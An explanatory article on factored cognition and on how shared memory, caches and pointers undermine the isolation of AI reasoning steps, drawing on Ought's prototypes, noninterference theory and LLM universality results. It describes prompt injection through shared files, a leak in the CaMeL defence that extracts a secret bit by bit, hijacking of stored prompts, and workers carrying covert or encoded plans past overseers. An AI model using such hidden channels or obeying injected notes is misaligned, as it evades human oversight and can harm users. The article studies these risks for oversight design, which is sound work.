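# Shared memory and the isolation of reasoning steps in AI systems

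## What it means for reasoning steps to be isolated

Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by splitting the thinking into many small pieces, with each worker seeing little of the whole. A worker, which may be a person with 15 minutes or a single call to a language model, does one step and then stops. The non-profit Ought took up the idea in the late 2010s as part of a plan for AI systems whose reasoning people could check. *Factored Cognition*, the project's introductory page, starts with a thought experiment. A person who has 15 minutes to answer a question from a field of physics they have never heard of will probably fail. The thought experiment then lets that person hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also get 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers come back at once. Every copy then gets 100 assistants of its own. Ought wanted to know what such a group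 could do and what, if anything, it couldn't.

The idea has since moved into products. Elicit, a company whose team did earlier work on factored cognition, builds its research tool out of bounded components and is preparing to run millions of AI workers. But workers in real systems usually share notes, files, memories and caches, all of which carry information from one step to another. Whether the steps are still isolated depends on what "isolated" means and on which of these routes the designer knew about.

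### A small question tree

In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a worker receives the question "What is 351 * 5019?" in a workspace, a record that holds the question, the sub-questions she has asked so far with their answers, and finally her reply. She can ask "What is 300 * 5019?", and a different worker gets that question in a fresh workspace of the same shape. Further sub-questions can cover the remainder, for instance like this:

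```
351 × 5019 ?            1,761,669
├── 300 × 5019 ?        1,505,700
│   └── 3 × 5019 ?         15,057
├── 50 × 5019 ?           250,950
└── 1 × 5019 ?              5,019
```

The worker on 50 × 5019 doesn't know that the original question involved 351, or that another worker is computing 300 × 5019. The worker at the top only has to add three numbers. The context of a step is everything the worker can see while doing it, and in this tree every context fits on a few lines. A budget keeps the tree from growing forever. Each worker decides how much of her own budget a sub-question may use, and the system deducts the amount actually used when the answer comes back.

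Without the budget, the tree becomes HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. Nobody can build this, but Christiano offered it as the most precise description he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", and he defined weaker versions in which a learning algorithm predicts the human. Readers asked how the recursion could stop. It stops if each Hugh answers what he can and splits the rest into simpler questions, as in the multiplication, but not if every Hugh passes the question on unchanged. Christiano conceded that HCH has no unique answer to questions for which the recursion never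 stops.

### The claim that no hidden state builds up

In a May 2018 presentation, Ought described workers who can reply, ask sub-questions or write intermediate notes in a scratchpad, which is part of the workspace. Information enters a workspace only through its question and the answers to its sub-questions. According to the presentation, showing each workspace to a different person for no more than about 15 minutes guarantees that there is "no unobserved latent state that is accumulated over time".

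Isolation concerns only "unobserved" state. State still builds up: answers move up the tree, notes stay in scratchpads, and pointers (short labels that stand for stored data) let a worker pass on a whole book without reading it. Ought claims that all of this sits in a record that someone could read, rather than in a worker's head.

The taxonomy page shows how soon that rule creates a need for written memory. If the top worker's clock keeps running while she waits for the answer to 300 × 5019, the whole tree has to finish within her 15 minutes. If the clock stops, she gets extra time to think, and the limit restricts little. Ought preferred to stop the clock and bring in a new worker after each sub-question. This loses whatever the earlier worker had in mind, which Ought thought was probably acceptable so long as workers can add notes to the workspace. This way of isolating workers therefore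 relies on shared state, meaning stored information that one step can change and that can affect another.

Designers accept these drawbacks because isolation would let an overseer inspect every influence on a step, prevent any step from pursuing a plan that outlasts it, and keep a corrupted step from affecting others. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues that people can better tell what each component is doing when there is less uninterpretable intermediate state. Drexler, who proposes organising AI systems as many bounded roles under human direction, contrasts tasks that have time and budget limits with agents whose open-ended goals may motivate secret plans to gain power. Containment matters most where workers read text from strangers. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe the standard attack, prompt injection, in which a model obeys text it was only supposed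 to read. Separate conversations can keep such text away from later actions. All three benefits are lost if a worker can leave a line that the next worker sees and no overseer does, because that line is an uninspected influence and can carry forward a plan or an injected instruction.

### A definition that a system can fail

Ought's wording is hard to test, since what counts as unobserved depends on who was looking. A stricter version starts from the declared inputs of a step: the question, data and answers that the design says it should receive. Hold those fixed, and vary what other steps knew or did. The step is isolated if the distribution of its outputs does not change. With *Y* for the output, *x* for the declared inputs and *r* for everything that happened in other steps, this reads:

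*P*(*Y* | do(*x*), do(*r*)) = *P*(*Y* | do(*x*), do(*r′*)) for every *x*, *r* and *r′*

The "do" marks a value that an experimenter sets, as opposed to one that turns up in the logs.

Suppose the workers in the multiplication tree are model calls that share a folder. We run the step 50 × 5019 a thousand times while the worker on 300 × 5019 behaves normally, then a thousand times while that worker leaves a file containing the instruction "round to the nearest thousand". If the step returns 250,950 in 990 of the first thousand runs and 900 of the second, with 251,000 making up most of the difference, it is not isolated. This is true even though nobody intended the file for this worker and the answer is still usually right.

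Question decomposition methods for language models split a question into parts, but only some of them isolate the parts. The sample transcripts in *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* include a question about whether Scooby Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model asks and answers its own sub-questions in one running text. By the time it estimates the size of the pouch, it has already written that Scooby Doo is a Great Dane and that Great Danes weigh up to 200 pounds. An isolated worker would get only the question about the pouch, so the expected conclusion could not bias its estimate, although the two estimates may well agree.

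The definition compares distributions because language models sample their outputs. Two runs can differ by chance alone, so any guarantee for such systems has to be probabilistic, as Garby and colleagues note. The definition also requires someone to set *r* because passive records can be misleading. Sub-questions of the same question tend to be hard together, so their errors will be correlated even if no information passes between them. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) supports this requirement with a theorem that, with the visible inputs fixed, probabilistic interference exists exactly when changing the protected inputs has a causal effect on the visible outputs.

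Results can be repeatable and still depend on an undeclared input. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) applied a definition of the same form to security benchmarks, which requires the verdict on a test case to have the same distribution whatever the state of irrelevant details. They ran one agent on 400 cases under two different hash seeds, a Python interpreter setting unrelated to the agent or the attack. The verdict changed in 59 cases. The seed decided the order in which the agent saw its tools, and so whether the attacker's tool came first or last. Rerunning the agent under the same seed reproduced all 400 verdicts. A builder who checked only that reruns agree would therefore have missed the dependence, which shows up only when comparing runs with different states.

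The definition has a loophole. If the entire shared folder is declared as an input to every step, every step counts as isolated, because nothing in the folder is left to vary. Calling a step isolated therefore means little without a list of its declared inputs, and a long or unreadable list loses most of the intended benefit of isolation. Isolation also does not remove correlation between steps. Two calls to the same model share the same training, so they can make the same mistake, or favour the same bad policy, without communicating.

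### Noninterference and confinement

Most of these ideas appeared in computer security decades before anyone split reasoning into steps. The definition of step isolation adapts noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* for machines that take commands from users and show each user some output. A group of users G does not interfere with a group G′ if, for every sequence of commands, deleting the commands that G issued leaves the output seen by each user in G′ unchanged. One of their examples concerns a file that does not exist at the start. If the commands that create, write, modify or delete the file do not interfere with a user, that user will always get the reply that it does not exist, no matter what others have done to it. Goguen and Meseguer call a group isolated when nothing can flow into or out of it. They also say that the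 approach works for entirely manual systems, so it covers people with scratchpads as well as model calls.

A question tree cannot meet the plain version, and should not, because the worker on 3 × 5019 ought to influence the top of the tree through the answer to 300 × 5019. Step isolation allows this influence by holding that answer fixed. Once the top worker has 1,505,700, how anyone arrived at it must make no difference to her. Goguen and Meseguer handle the same need with a policy that lets two groups communicate only through a named set of commands. Any command outside the set must leave the other group's outputs unchanged. *AgentSecBench* (2026) applies this structure to AI agents, where the question is whether untrusted text can affect a protected outcome beyond an explicitly allowed leakage.

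The 1982 definition of noninterference is deterministic, and *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) credits Gray with the first probabilistic one. Garby and colleagues proved a noninterference theorem, with machine-checked proofs, for every program in a small language for writing agents, including agents that generate and run code. The theorem does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a run finishes. *PACE* (2026), a defence that works at the boundary between an agent and its tools, uses probabilistic noninterference as a standard for comparison and does not claim to meet it. That seems more realistic for a system assembled from existing parts, where the builder controls only some of the places through which information moves.

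*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives data to a program someone else wrote and wants to be sure the program cannot pass anything on to anyone but the customer. Lampson's starting requirement is that a confined program be memoryless, meaning that it must not preserve information within itself from one call to the next. Otherwise it could store the customer's data and give it to the program's owner when the owner next calls it.

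A program that remembers nothing between calls can still leak data. Lampson also lists leaks through permanent files, temporary files that the owner reads before the program deletes them, messages to other processes, the amount on the bill, and the program's effect on the speed of the machine. A program can even leak data without writing anything. If the operating system refuses to open a file for writing while another program is reading it, a program can send one bit by opening or closing a file that others can test, and three such files are enough to send a stream of bits. A rule that a confined program may call no other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought it quite impractical, and doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Lampson was concerned with what gets out of a program, and step isolation concerns what gets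 into a step, but data can leave one and enter the other through the same channel. The same warning applies to model calls, which keep nothing between requests unless someone stores it for them, but can write to many places.

### Where shared state sits

Most sharing between workers happens through a few kinds of storage. A scratchpad holds the notes of one workspace and becomes shared state as soon as a second worker takes over. A shared workspace stays open after its first answer so that many workers can improve it. In Ought's persistent variant, a changed answer marks the parent workspace as stale, and another worker has to revisit it. Files sit outside any single workspace, and every worker with write access can change what a later worker reads. An agent writes to long-term memory in one session and retrieves from it in later ones, so a step in one task can affect a step in a later task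 that nobody had thought of at the time.

A cache stores finished work so that the system doesn't have to repeat it. Ought's presentation proposed a cache that saves each worker's action and reuses it whenever exactly the same context comes up again. If the first worker to compute 50 × 5019 mistakenly writes 250,590 instead of 250,950, everyone who later asks that question gets the same wrong answer. Language-model servers keep a lower-level cache, the KV cache, which holds the key and value vectors the model has computed for text it has already processed.

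### Declared and undeclared channels

These stores break isolation only if stored information reaches a step by a route that the design doesn't list. A worker's answer to its parent travels by a declared channel, so the parent expects it and an overseer knows to look there. The file containing the instruction "round to the nearest thousand" reached the worker on 50 × 5019 by an undeclared channel. Ought saw this problem early and preferred data structures that workers cannot change in place. Ought wrote that if a change can affect distant parts of the tree without passing through the parent, it becomes less clear what a worker is supposed to do.

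Steps can also share information openly. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program gives a model a long set of instructions for extracting British postcodes, then forks the conversation once for each of three addresses. Each fork inherits the instructions, which are a declared input, and the program discards the fork once it has the postcode. Nothing in the conversation about one address can affect how the model handles another. But if the model had written a file while working on the first address, discarding the fork would not have removed it.

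Some undeclared channels are easy to overlook because they look like bookkeeping. Ought's budgets resemble the bill on Lampson's list. Each sub-question returns the number of calls it used along with its answer, so a worker who uses 37 calls instead of 36 gives the parent extra information. The parent then has fewer calls left for the next sub-question, so the number also affects a sibling. A designer can make this channel explicit by declaring the budget as an input, but information can still pass through it.

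Garby and colleagues found a more damaging case in CaMeL, a defence that labels data by its source and blocks forbidden flows. CaMeL tracks these labels inside an ordinary retry loop, but it doesn't track the loop itself. Whether CaMeL blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop reveals whether it did, which leaks one bit. Because the loop can run again, a program that adapts its attempts can extract the whole secret bit by bit.

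Declaring a channel does not make its contents safe. A reader of paulfchristiano's post on HCH imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes any human who reads it into returning the same answer. It would spread up the tree through declared channels alone, so every step would still satisfy the definition of isolation. Stopping it would require either limiting what an answer may contain or having a worker who can check an answer without being manipulated by it.

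## Working out what workers can compute together through shared memory

Isolation limits what can influence a single step, but it hardly limits what many steps can do together, because a worker that retains nothing can still continue from the previous worker's notes. With enough workers and a memory they can all read and write, the group can do whatever one agent with the same memory could do by running for much longer. Limiting each worker to 15 minutes, or to one model call, therefore may not limit what the whole system can do.

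### Passing notes down a line

The simplest way to get more than 15 minutes of thinking, in Ought's taxonomy, is iteration: one worker after another takes up the same task. With three calls it looks like this:

```
f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))
```

H is a human worker and x is the task. The number is how many calls remain after hers, and the last item is the partial answer she receives. The innermost call runs first, so the first worker gets the task, the number 2 and the placeholder "init". She passes her notes to a second worker, who passes notes to a third. The third worker has no calls left, so she has to answer. Ought's one condition was that workers must be able to read and write the notes in the time they have.

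To see why this amounts to one long-running agent, suppose that a single agent did the whole job and call everything it remembers after *t* steps *s*ₜ. Some rule *F* takes it from one step to the next:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*s*ₜ)

Suppose the agent writes *s*ₜ to the shared memory and stops. A new worker reads it, applies *F*, writes down *s*ₜ₊₁ and stops too. After any number of workers, the memory holds exactly what the single agent would have remembered at that point. If *F* involves chance, the memory's contents have the same probability distribution as what the single agent would have remembered. This assumes that the agent can write down everything it remembers, that every worker applies *F* correctly, and that applying *F* once fits within one worker's budget.

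The budget looks like the weak point, since *s*ₜ could grow to the size of a library. Ought got around this with a Turing machine, an imaginary computer with an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. The table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state for each combination of state and symbol. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. In Ought's construction, each worker carries out one step of such a machine, so she needs access only to the current cell. The tape is a doubly linked list, in which each cell points to both its neighbours, so the work can move in either direction without anyone holding the whole tape. Ought also thought its system was close enough to the programming language Scheme for workers to run a small Scheme interpreter from a well-known textbook.

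### Adding 1 to 1011

Suppose the tape holds the binary number 1011, which is 11 in decimal, and the group has to add 1. Every worker gets the same instructions, and work starts at the right-hand end. A worker who sees a 1 and the word "carry" writes 0 and passes "carry" to the left. A worker who sees a 0 or a blank and the word "carry" writes 1 and stops.

| Worker | Sees | Writes | Passes on | Tape afterwards |
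|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, "carry" | 0 | "carry", to the left | 1010 |
| 2 | 1, "carry" | 0 | "carry", to the left | 1000 |
| 3 | 0, "carry" | 1 | nothing | 1100 |

The tape now holds 1100, which is binary for 12. No worker saw the original number or the result. The first two workers had identical contexts, so neither could tell which digit she was changing, and nobody looked at the leading 1. The same instructions would work on a number with a million digits.

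Each of these steps is isolated if its declared inputs are the digit and the note. If those two stay fixed, the second worker still writes 0, whatever else changes about the other workers. So a system can pass a perfect isolation test at every step while carrying out a calculation that none of its workers could recognise.

### A language model with a dictionary

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an existing language model could serve as the worker. A model that reads at most 4,096 tokens and always gives the same reply to the same input has a finite number of possible inputs, so someone could in principle write out its whole behaviour as a finite table. On its own, it is therefore a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Such a machine can't check whether an arbitrarily long run of opening brackets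 is followed by the same number of closing brackets, because it would run out of states to count with.

Schuurmans added a read-write memory in the form of a dictionary that stores text under names. A short program then repeats this loop:

1. Fetch the prompt stored under the name "op".
2. Fill the gaps in the prompt with other stored values, including the symbol on the current tape cell.
3. Send the prompt to the model.
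4. Search the reply for assignments and save the new values in the dictionary.
5. Stop if "op" now holds the word "halt", and otherwise start again.

The model acts as the processor, and the dictionary acts as the rest of the computer. Schuurmans used the loop to simulate U15,2, a very small universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, and wrote one prompt for each state. For example, if the machine reads 0 in state A, it should write 0, move right and go to state B. The model's reply to prompt A must then assign 0 to the current cell, add 1 to the stored position, and put prompt B into "op".

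Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so only 29 cases need checking. Schuurmans tested all 29 on Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, with its randomness turned off, and the model got every one right. These tests are enough to cover the infinitely many computations U15,2 can run, because every step is one of the 29 cases. If the simulation matches the machine at one step, it therefore also matches at the next.

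Finding a model that would follow rules was harder than providing the memory. Schuurmans described the model's behaviour as brittle, and other models failed. Conditionals were the biggest difficulty, because "if-then" worked but "if-then-else" never became reliable.

### Memory without a dictionary

The program that searches the replies also does some of the computation, so the universality might not come from the model alone. Schuurmans had restricted the program to operations a finite automaton could perform, so it could not be universal by itself. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini still thought the program weakened the result, and they removed it in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024). Instead, the model reads two symbols at the front of a long string and adds one or two symbols at the end. The reading window then moves forward by one symbol, and the process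 repeats. This arrangement is called a Lag system, and computer scientists have known since the 1960s that it is universal. The Lag system that simulates U15,2 needs 2,027 rules, and gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied all of them correctly with a single system prompt.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and found a prompt that made Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct follow every one. They used no memory apart from the string. Removing the database from a system therefore does not remove shared state if later calls still read the output of earlier ones, because that output provides enough memory for the argument to apply.

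Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, seem to contradict this. They prove that a single fixed transformer with finite numerical precision cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it can reason in writing first. The two results differ in how the model reads its text. In a Lag system, each call reads two symbols and something outside the model moves the window. The single transformer must read the whole growing text at once, and with limited precision it eventually can't tell different long inputs apart. Qiao and colleagues then add a memory and simple tools for copying pieces in and out of it, and prove that transformers of the same kind can simulate any Turing machine, using one agent cycle per machine step. The title of *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*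 (2026) describes the same dependence.

The form of the memory matters less. *Neural Paging* (2026) keeps the tape in blocks with addresses and needs a memory that grows with the input. Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, uses a graph whose nodes serve as tape cells. The agent has no state of its own, so even the machine's current state is stored in a neighbouring node. However, Viriyasuthee's agents lose their universality if they can only extend a tree of finite notes and never rewrite it. Garrison (2024), in *Memory makes computation universal, remember?*, achieves universality without rewriting, as long as workers can look up every earlier write and when it happened.

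Qiao and colleagues also tried the idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. In the agent version, one call picks the next operator, another call gets only that operator and its two numbers, and a tool puts the result back into the stored expression. The model GLM4.5-air got 72.92% right in a single call and 83.38% as an agent. At 30 operators, the agent version scored 18 to 35 percentage points higher for the three models tested. On short expressions it sometimes did no better, or did worse, because every extra call can fail. As an agent, GLM4.5-air made fewer mathematical mistakes (126, down from 341), but more of its replies were cut short or in the wrong format (90, up from 11).

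### Two examples that automated everything after them

In Schuurmans's machine, an author had to write out every rule. Ought found that a person could also supply the rules by working through examples. Its prototype Affable, which Derek Elkins wrote, records what people do in a question-answering tree and reuses their actions. Elkins used it to implement the CEK machine, which evaluates expressions in the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language where everything is a function.

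A person went through the question "What does [expression] evaluate to?" for two expressions:

```
(λx.x)(λy.y)
(λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z)
```

The first expression takes a function that returns its input and applies it to another function of the same kind. The second takes two functions and returns the first. After these two, Affable could evaluate every later expression without human help, including programs that loop forever and exponentiation with numbers encoded as functions.

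This works because evaluating an expression takes only a few kinds of step, however long the expression is. When a worker acts without looking at the data behind a pointer, the system can reuse her action whatever the data is. The second example was probably necessary because it makes the machine look past the most recent variable to find an older one, which never happens in the first. Elkins checked the result by reading the recorded actions as program code, but most overseers of shared memory will find checking harder. Because the system reuses recorded actions, an unlimited number of later evaluations also depend on what one person did in two examples.

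### How hard a problem a question tree can solve

A question tree can act as a memory even if there is no separate store, since a question can carry data. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, used this to work out how hard a problem HCH could solve in principle. The measure is a complexity class, a set of problems that a computer can solve within some limit on time or memory:

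- P contains problems that take polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
- PSPACE limits the memory to a polynomial amount and leaves the time open.
- EXP allows exponential time.
- R contains every problem that some program can decide at all, provided that the program always halts.

Hubinger models the human as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and can consult a trained model, with each consultation counting as one step. A proposal "accesses" a class of problems if, for every problem in it, the human has a strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. A model is optimal if it achieves the best possible score in training, which for HCH means imitating the human perfectly.

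The proof that HCH without pointers reaches PSPACE is similar to Ought's iteration. Given the original problem, the human asks the model about a Turing machine in its starting position, with the whole tape written out in the question. When she receives such a question, she works out one step of the machine. She returns the result if the machine has accepted or rejected, and otherwise asks the model about the new position and passes on the answer. An optimal model is right when the machine is about to halt, so it is also right one step earlier, and so on back to the start. In the addition example, the questions would contain 1011, then 1010, then 1000. The human must copy the tape in polynomial time, so this proof only covers machines that use a polynomial amount of memory.

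A commenter improved this to EXP by not passing the tape at all, and Hubinger, who had been working on a similar proof, updated the list. Each question now asks either whether cell *x* holds a particular symbol at time *t* or whether the head is at *x* at that time. In an exponentially long computation, *x* and *t* can be enormous, but writing them down takes only a polynomial number of digits. Each answer follows from a fixed number of answers about the previous moment, and at time 0 the worker can read it off the input. The tree never stores the tape and instead works out each cell again whenever a question depends on it. Each question leads to several more about the previous moment, so without a cache the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of steps.

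With pointers, HCH can solve every problem in R, the class of decidable problems. The questions contain pointers to the two halves of the Turing machine's tape, stored as doubly linked lists, so the human can carry out a step without copying the tape, however long it gets. All these results are lower bounds, so the schemes might be able to do more.

One commenter raised a serious objection to the word "optimal", arguing that nobody can build an optimal model in practice. Such a model would solve problems outside P (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that PSPACE is larger than P), and no machine we can build will do that. If the arguments for the safety of these schemes concern optimal models, they don't apply to anything people will train. Hubinger mostly agreed and said designers would need guarantees that hold for models that aren't optimal, though he didn't think this was necessarily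 bad news for the proposals.

Other readers doubted that the complexity classes are a good measure of what people can do. A person can solve a small puzzle of a type that, as far as anyone knows, is outside P, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P. One of these readers also doubted that the proofs are a useful guide to practice, because they rely on simulating Turing machines and no one expects these systems to work that way.

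The objection is strong against trusting HCH because of its optimum, but it gives much less support to the hope that short questions will keep a group of workers weak. The proofs show that short questions alone impose very little limit in principle, and that anything that holds a real group back will be limited resources, errors or the lack of a good strategy.

### A million steps without an error

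Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, ran a line of workers long enough to test this. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1), and MAKER made all of them correctly using gpt-4.1-mini, a relatively small model even then.

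Each call received the rules of the puzzle, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the position of every disk. It returned one move and the new positions. A program passed both to the next call and discarded the model's reasoning. Because every call received the state of the whole puzzle, this was Ought's iteration with over a million steps, not the construction in which a worker sees one cell. That state fits in 32 bits, since twenty disks have only about 3.5 billion legal arrangements.

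Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy so they could test execution separately from what they call insight, the ability to come up with a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is.

Even with a perfect strategy, a worker that makes one mistake in a thousand steps has practically no chance of getting through a million. MAKER therefore asked several calls about each step and accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability *p*, there is only one competing wrong answer and errors are independent, the chance of getting all *s* steps right is:

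P(no errors) = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

For *p* = 0.999 and 1,048,575 steps, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three, which MAKER used, gives 99.9%. MAKER also discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in them.

Isolating the calls from each other could not make their errors fully independent. Step 10,241 took 18 votes because several calls read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, treated disk 14 as the top disk, and put disk 13 on it.

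According to Meyerson and colleagues, such small steps could make AI safer, because a designer can restrict what each call sees and affects, and independent votes make it harder for calls to collude. MAKER does seem to put unusually tight limits on what one call can pass to the next. The program accepts only a valid move and three lists that contain each disk exactly once, so a call can't add a comment. A call that tried to signal through the position it reports would normally be outvoted. But these checks don't protect the strategy, and if someone had put a different one in the prompts, the system would have carried it out just as accurately.

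### Where the program comes from

Universality concerns what a group could compute with the right program, not which program it will run. Lewandowski and colleagues illustrate this with untrained networks that had random weights. They trained only a codebook that translates symbols into inputs for the network and translates its outputs back. Above a certain size, these networks also carried out all 1,857 rules. A random network has no aims, so universality can't be evidence that a system has any. On their account, training makes a model easier to program but adds nothing to what it could compute in principle.

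In three systems, people supplied the plan that the workers followed. Schuurmans wrote the prompts for U15,2, Elkins's machine relied on human examples, and the MAKER researchers provided the strategy. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the workers do more of the planning, so that calls partly decided what later calls would do. Some calls suggested ways of splitting a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the suggestions, and the process repeated on the parts. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

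A program can also enter through the shared data. In Schuurmans's machine, the next prompt is stored in the same dictionary as the tape, and any reply can change it by assigning a new value to "op". This makes the machine programmable, but it also means that an attacker who gets the right assignment into one reply controls every later step, even though each later call does exactly what its prompt asks. In MAKER, a reply can change the position of the disks but never the strategy. Keeping the instructions where workers can't write is an easy precaution. It helps less with open-ended work, where workers exchange ordinary prose, because a language model can treat any sentence in its notes as an instruction.

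The remaining possibility is that the workers start a plan themselves. Copies of one model tend to respond to the same notes in the same way, so a worker that finds half a plan might well continue it. The equivalence argument shows only that this could happen. How likely it is depends on the model's training and can't be derived from proofs about Turing machines. Training may not offer full control, either. Schuurmans (2025), in *Language Models and Computation*, a talk on the same line of work, warned of severe computational limits on what further training can do to make models easier to direct.

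### What the notes leave out

The argument also assumed that the agent could write down everything it remembers, which people can't do. Something is therefore lost at every change of worker, and Ought saw that overwriting notes makes this worse. A single person editing a document remembers the earlier versions, while a new worker sees only the current one. After the addition above, the tape reads 1100, and nobody can tell from it whether the group added 1 to 1011 or someone simply typed 1100. Ought suggested defining the job from the start as making one change to a workspace, instead of trying to imitate one person with a continuous memory.

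Ought's Relay experiments show how inefficient working through shared notes can be. Participants each worked on a maths or programming puzzle for 10 minutes, then left notes in a shared document and a code editor for the next person. With a programming environment and enough turns, such a group could in principle compute anything. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts at 40 problems, which took about 47 hours, and solved four.

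That is weak evidence against splitting up work, because some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone and only 25 of the problems got five or more attempts. But the handovers did cause some of the trouble. People couldn't be sure that the strangers before them hadn't introduced bugs, and they needed several tries to learn to set things up for the next person instead of rushing ahead. Tidying the notes, writing tests and keeping a list of tasks seemed to help, and all three put into writing what would otherwise have been lost when a worker left.

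The same loss benefits safety. A model call may form an intention while it computes, but the intention ends with the call unless something outside the call records it. Any plan that outlasts a worker must either be stored in the shared memory in some form or be one that each new worker would come up with again from the same inputs. An overseer can search the memory for stored plans, although they might be in a code that only the workers can read.

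### What "equivalent to one agent" establishes

The equivalence holds for any agent whose memory fits in the store and whose individual steps fit within a worker's budget. For each such agent, some set of instructions and notes would make a line of workers behave exactly like it. A system can therefore pursue a long plan even if each of its parts soon forgets everything, contrary to one common argument for safety. Nor can a designer infer the system's limits from those of its individual workers.

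It doesn't follow that a particular system is such an agent, has goals, or would behave like one long session with the same model. The equivalence also ignores efficiency. Reading comprehension questions that took one person 5 to 10 minutes took Ought's groups at least one or two hours. No real system has the unlimited memory that universality requires, but this is little comfort because, as a commenter on Hubinger's post noted, a laptop is also a finite state machine.

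So an overseer needs to do more than check steps one at a time. Ought worried that even if well-meaning workers each acted sensibly in the context they saw, the whole computation could go wrong because nobody sees all of it. Ought proposed a command that turns the entire tree of workspaces into data for other workers to examine. But those workers would also see only small pieces, and understanding a large computation in small pieces is as hard as the problems the tree is meant to solve. Ought suspected that a group of workers might already need to be good at this before the command could help them improve.

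## Passing data by pointer instead of as text

A worker who reads 250 words a minute can read 3,750 words in 15 minutes, but would need nearly seven hours to read a 100,000-word novel. If workers can send each other only plain text, they can't ask Ought's example question, why the protagonist crashed the car in a certain book, because the question would have to include the whole book. They also can't delegate the writing of an essay that is too long to send back as an answer.

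Splitting the task doesn't help, because a worker has to receive the data before she can split it. Ought pointed out that text-only workers couldn't even sort a list of a million elements. At one element per second, the first worker would need more than 11 days just to read the list.

Ought's solution was to let workers put part of a message in square brackets. The system stores that part separately and shows the recipient a pointer in its place. The question about the car crash then reads "Why did the protagonist crash the car in #1?", and the recipient can open #1 or pass it on unopened. A message can contain further pointers, so if the sender stored the book as a linked list, opening #1 shows only the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. Recipients can return long answers in the same way, for example as "the essay that begins with #4 and continues with #5".

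A worker can often do her part without reading the data. Suppose she has to apply the instruction in #1 to every item in #2. She opens #2 just far enough to see one pointer to the first item and another to the remaining items, and gives each to a different worker along with #1. She would do the same with any other instruction and items, so her step is isolated from their contents. Text she hasn't read also can't manipulate her, so pointers help protect against injected instructions. But a worker usually has to read the text eventually, and that worker is still exposed.

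### Mosaic

Ought built two prototypes with pointers in 2018. One was Mosaic, a web app by Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber in which people create and edit trees of questions and answers and pass pointers between them. The first version had no automation and could not divide work between users, so Ought tried it only informally, with one person at a time. Someone who fills in a whole tree alone remembers every workspace they have seen, so Ought planned tests with about five people to find out how much harder the work becomes with "true isolation".

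Before running larger experiments, Ought added a scheduler that kept two people from working on the same workspace at once and made sure sub-questions were finished before their parents. Mosaic also began automatically turning any text in square brackets into a pointer. In early internal tests, people had to follow rules such as not opening too many pointers. Ought (2018) dropped these rules to make participation simpler, and participants could then do anything the software allowed. A limit on reading is easy to lose in this way if it exists only as an instruction.

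Ought later thought it should perhaps have worked out the concepts in a command-line program before building Mosaic, its graphical app, and it expected to rewrite large parts of Mosaic. Ben Weinstein-Raun wrote that command-line program, *Patchwork*, for Ought. It is small enough that you can see exactly what each worker can access.

### What a Patchwork worker sees and does

Patchwork shows a worker one context at a time. It has four fields:

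- a pointer to the predecessor, an earlier version of the same workspace
- the question
- the scratchpad
- the sub-questions so far, each with a pointer to its answer and a pointer to the workspace that produced the answer

The worker can read the question, the scratchpad and the text of the sub-questions from the start. Everything else is locked, so the worker sees only a label. `$q1` stands for the first sub-question, `$a1` for its answer and `$w1` for the workspace that produced the answer, while other data gets a plain number such as `$12`. Once a worker opens a pointer, the label and its content appear together in brackets, as in `[$1: Hello, world]`.

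The worker then takes one of four actions:

| Action | Effect | What it leaves in the workspaces |
|---|---|---|
| `ask` | Creates a sub-question | The sub-question |
| `scratch` | Replaces the contents of the scratchpad | The new notes |
| `unlock` | Shows what is behind a pointer | Nothing |
| `reply` | Answers the question | The answer, which the parent can open |

Each action creates one or more new contexts and leaves existing ones unchanged. The scheduler determines who sees the new contexts and when. Different people can therefore take consecutive steps in the same workspace.

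### Checking whether a list is sorted

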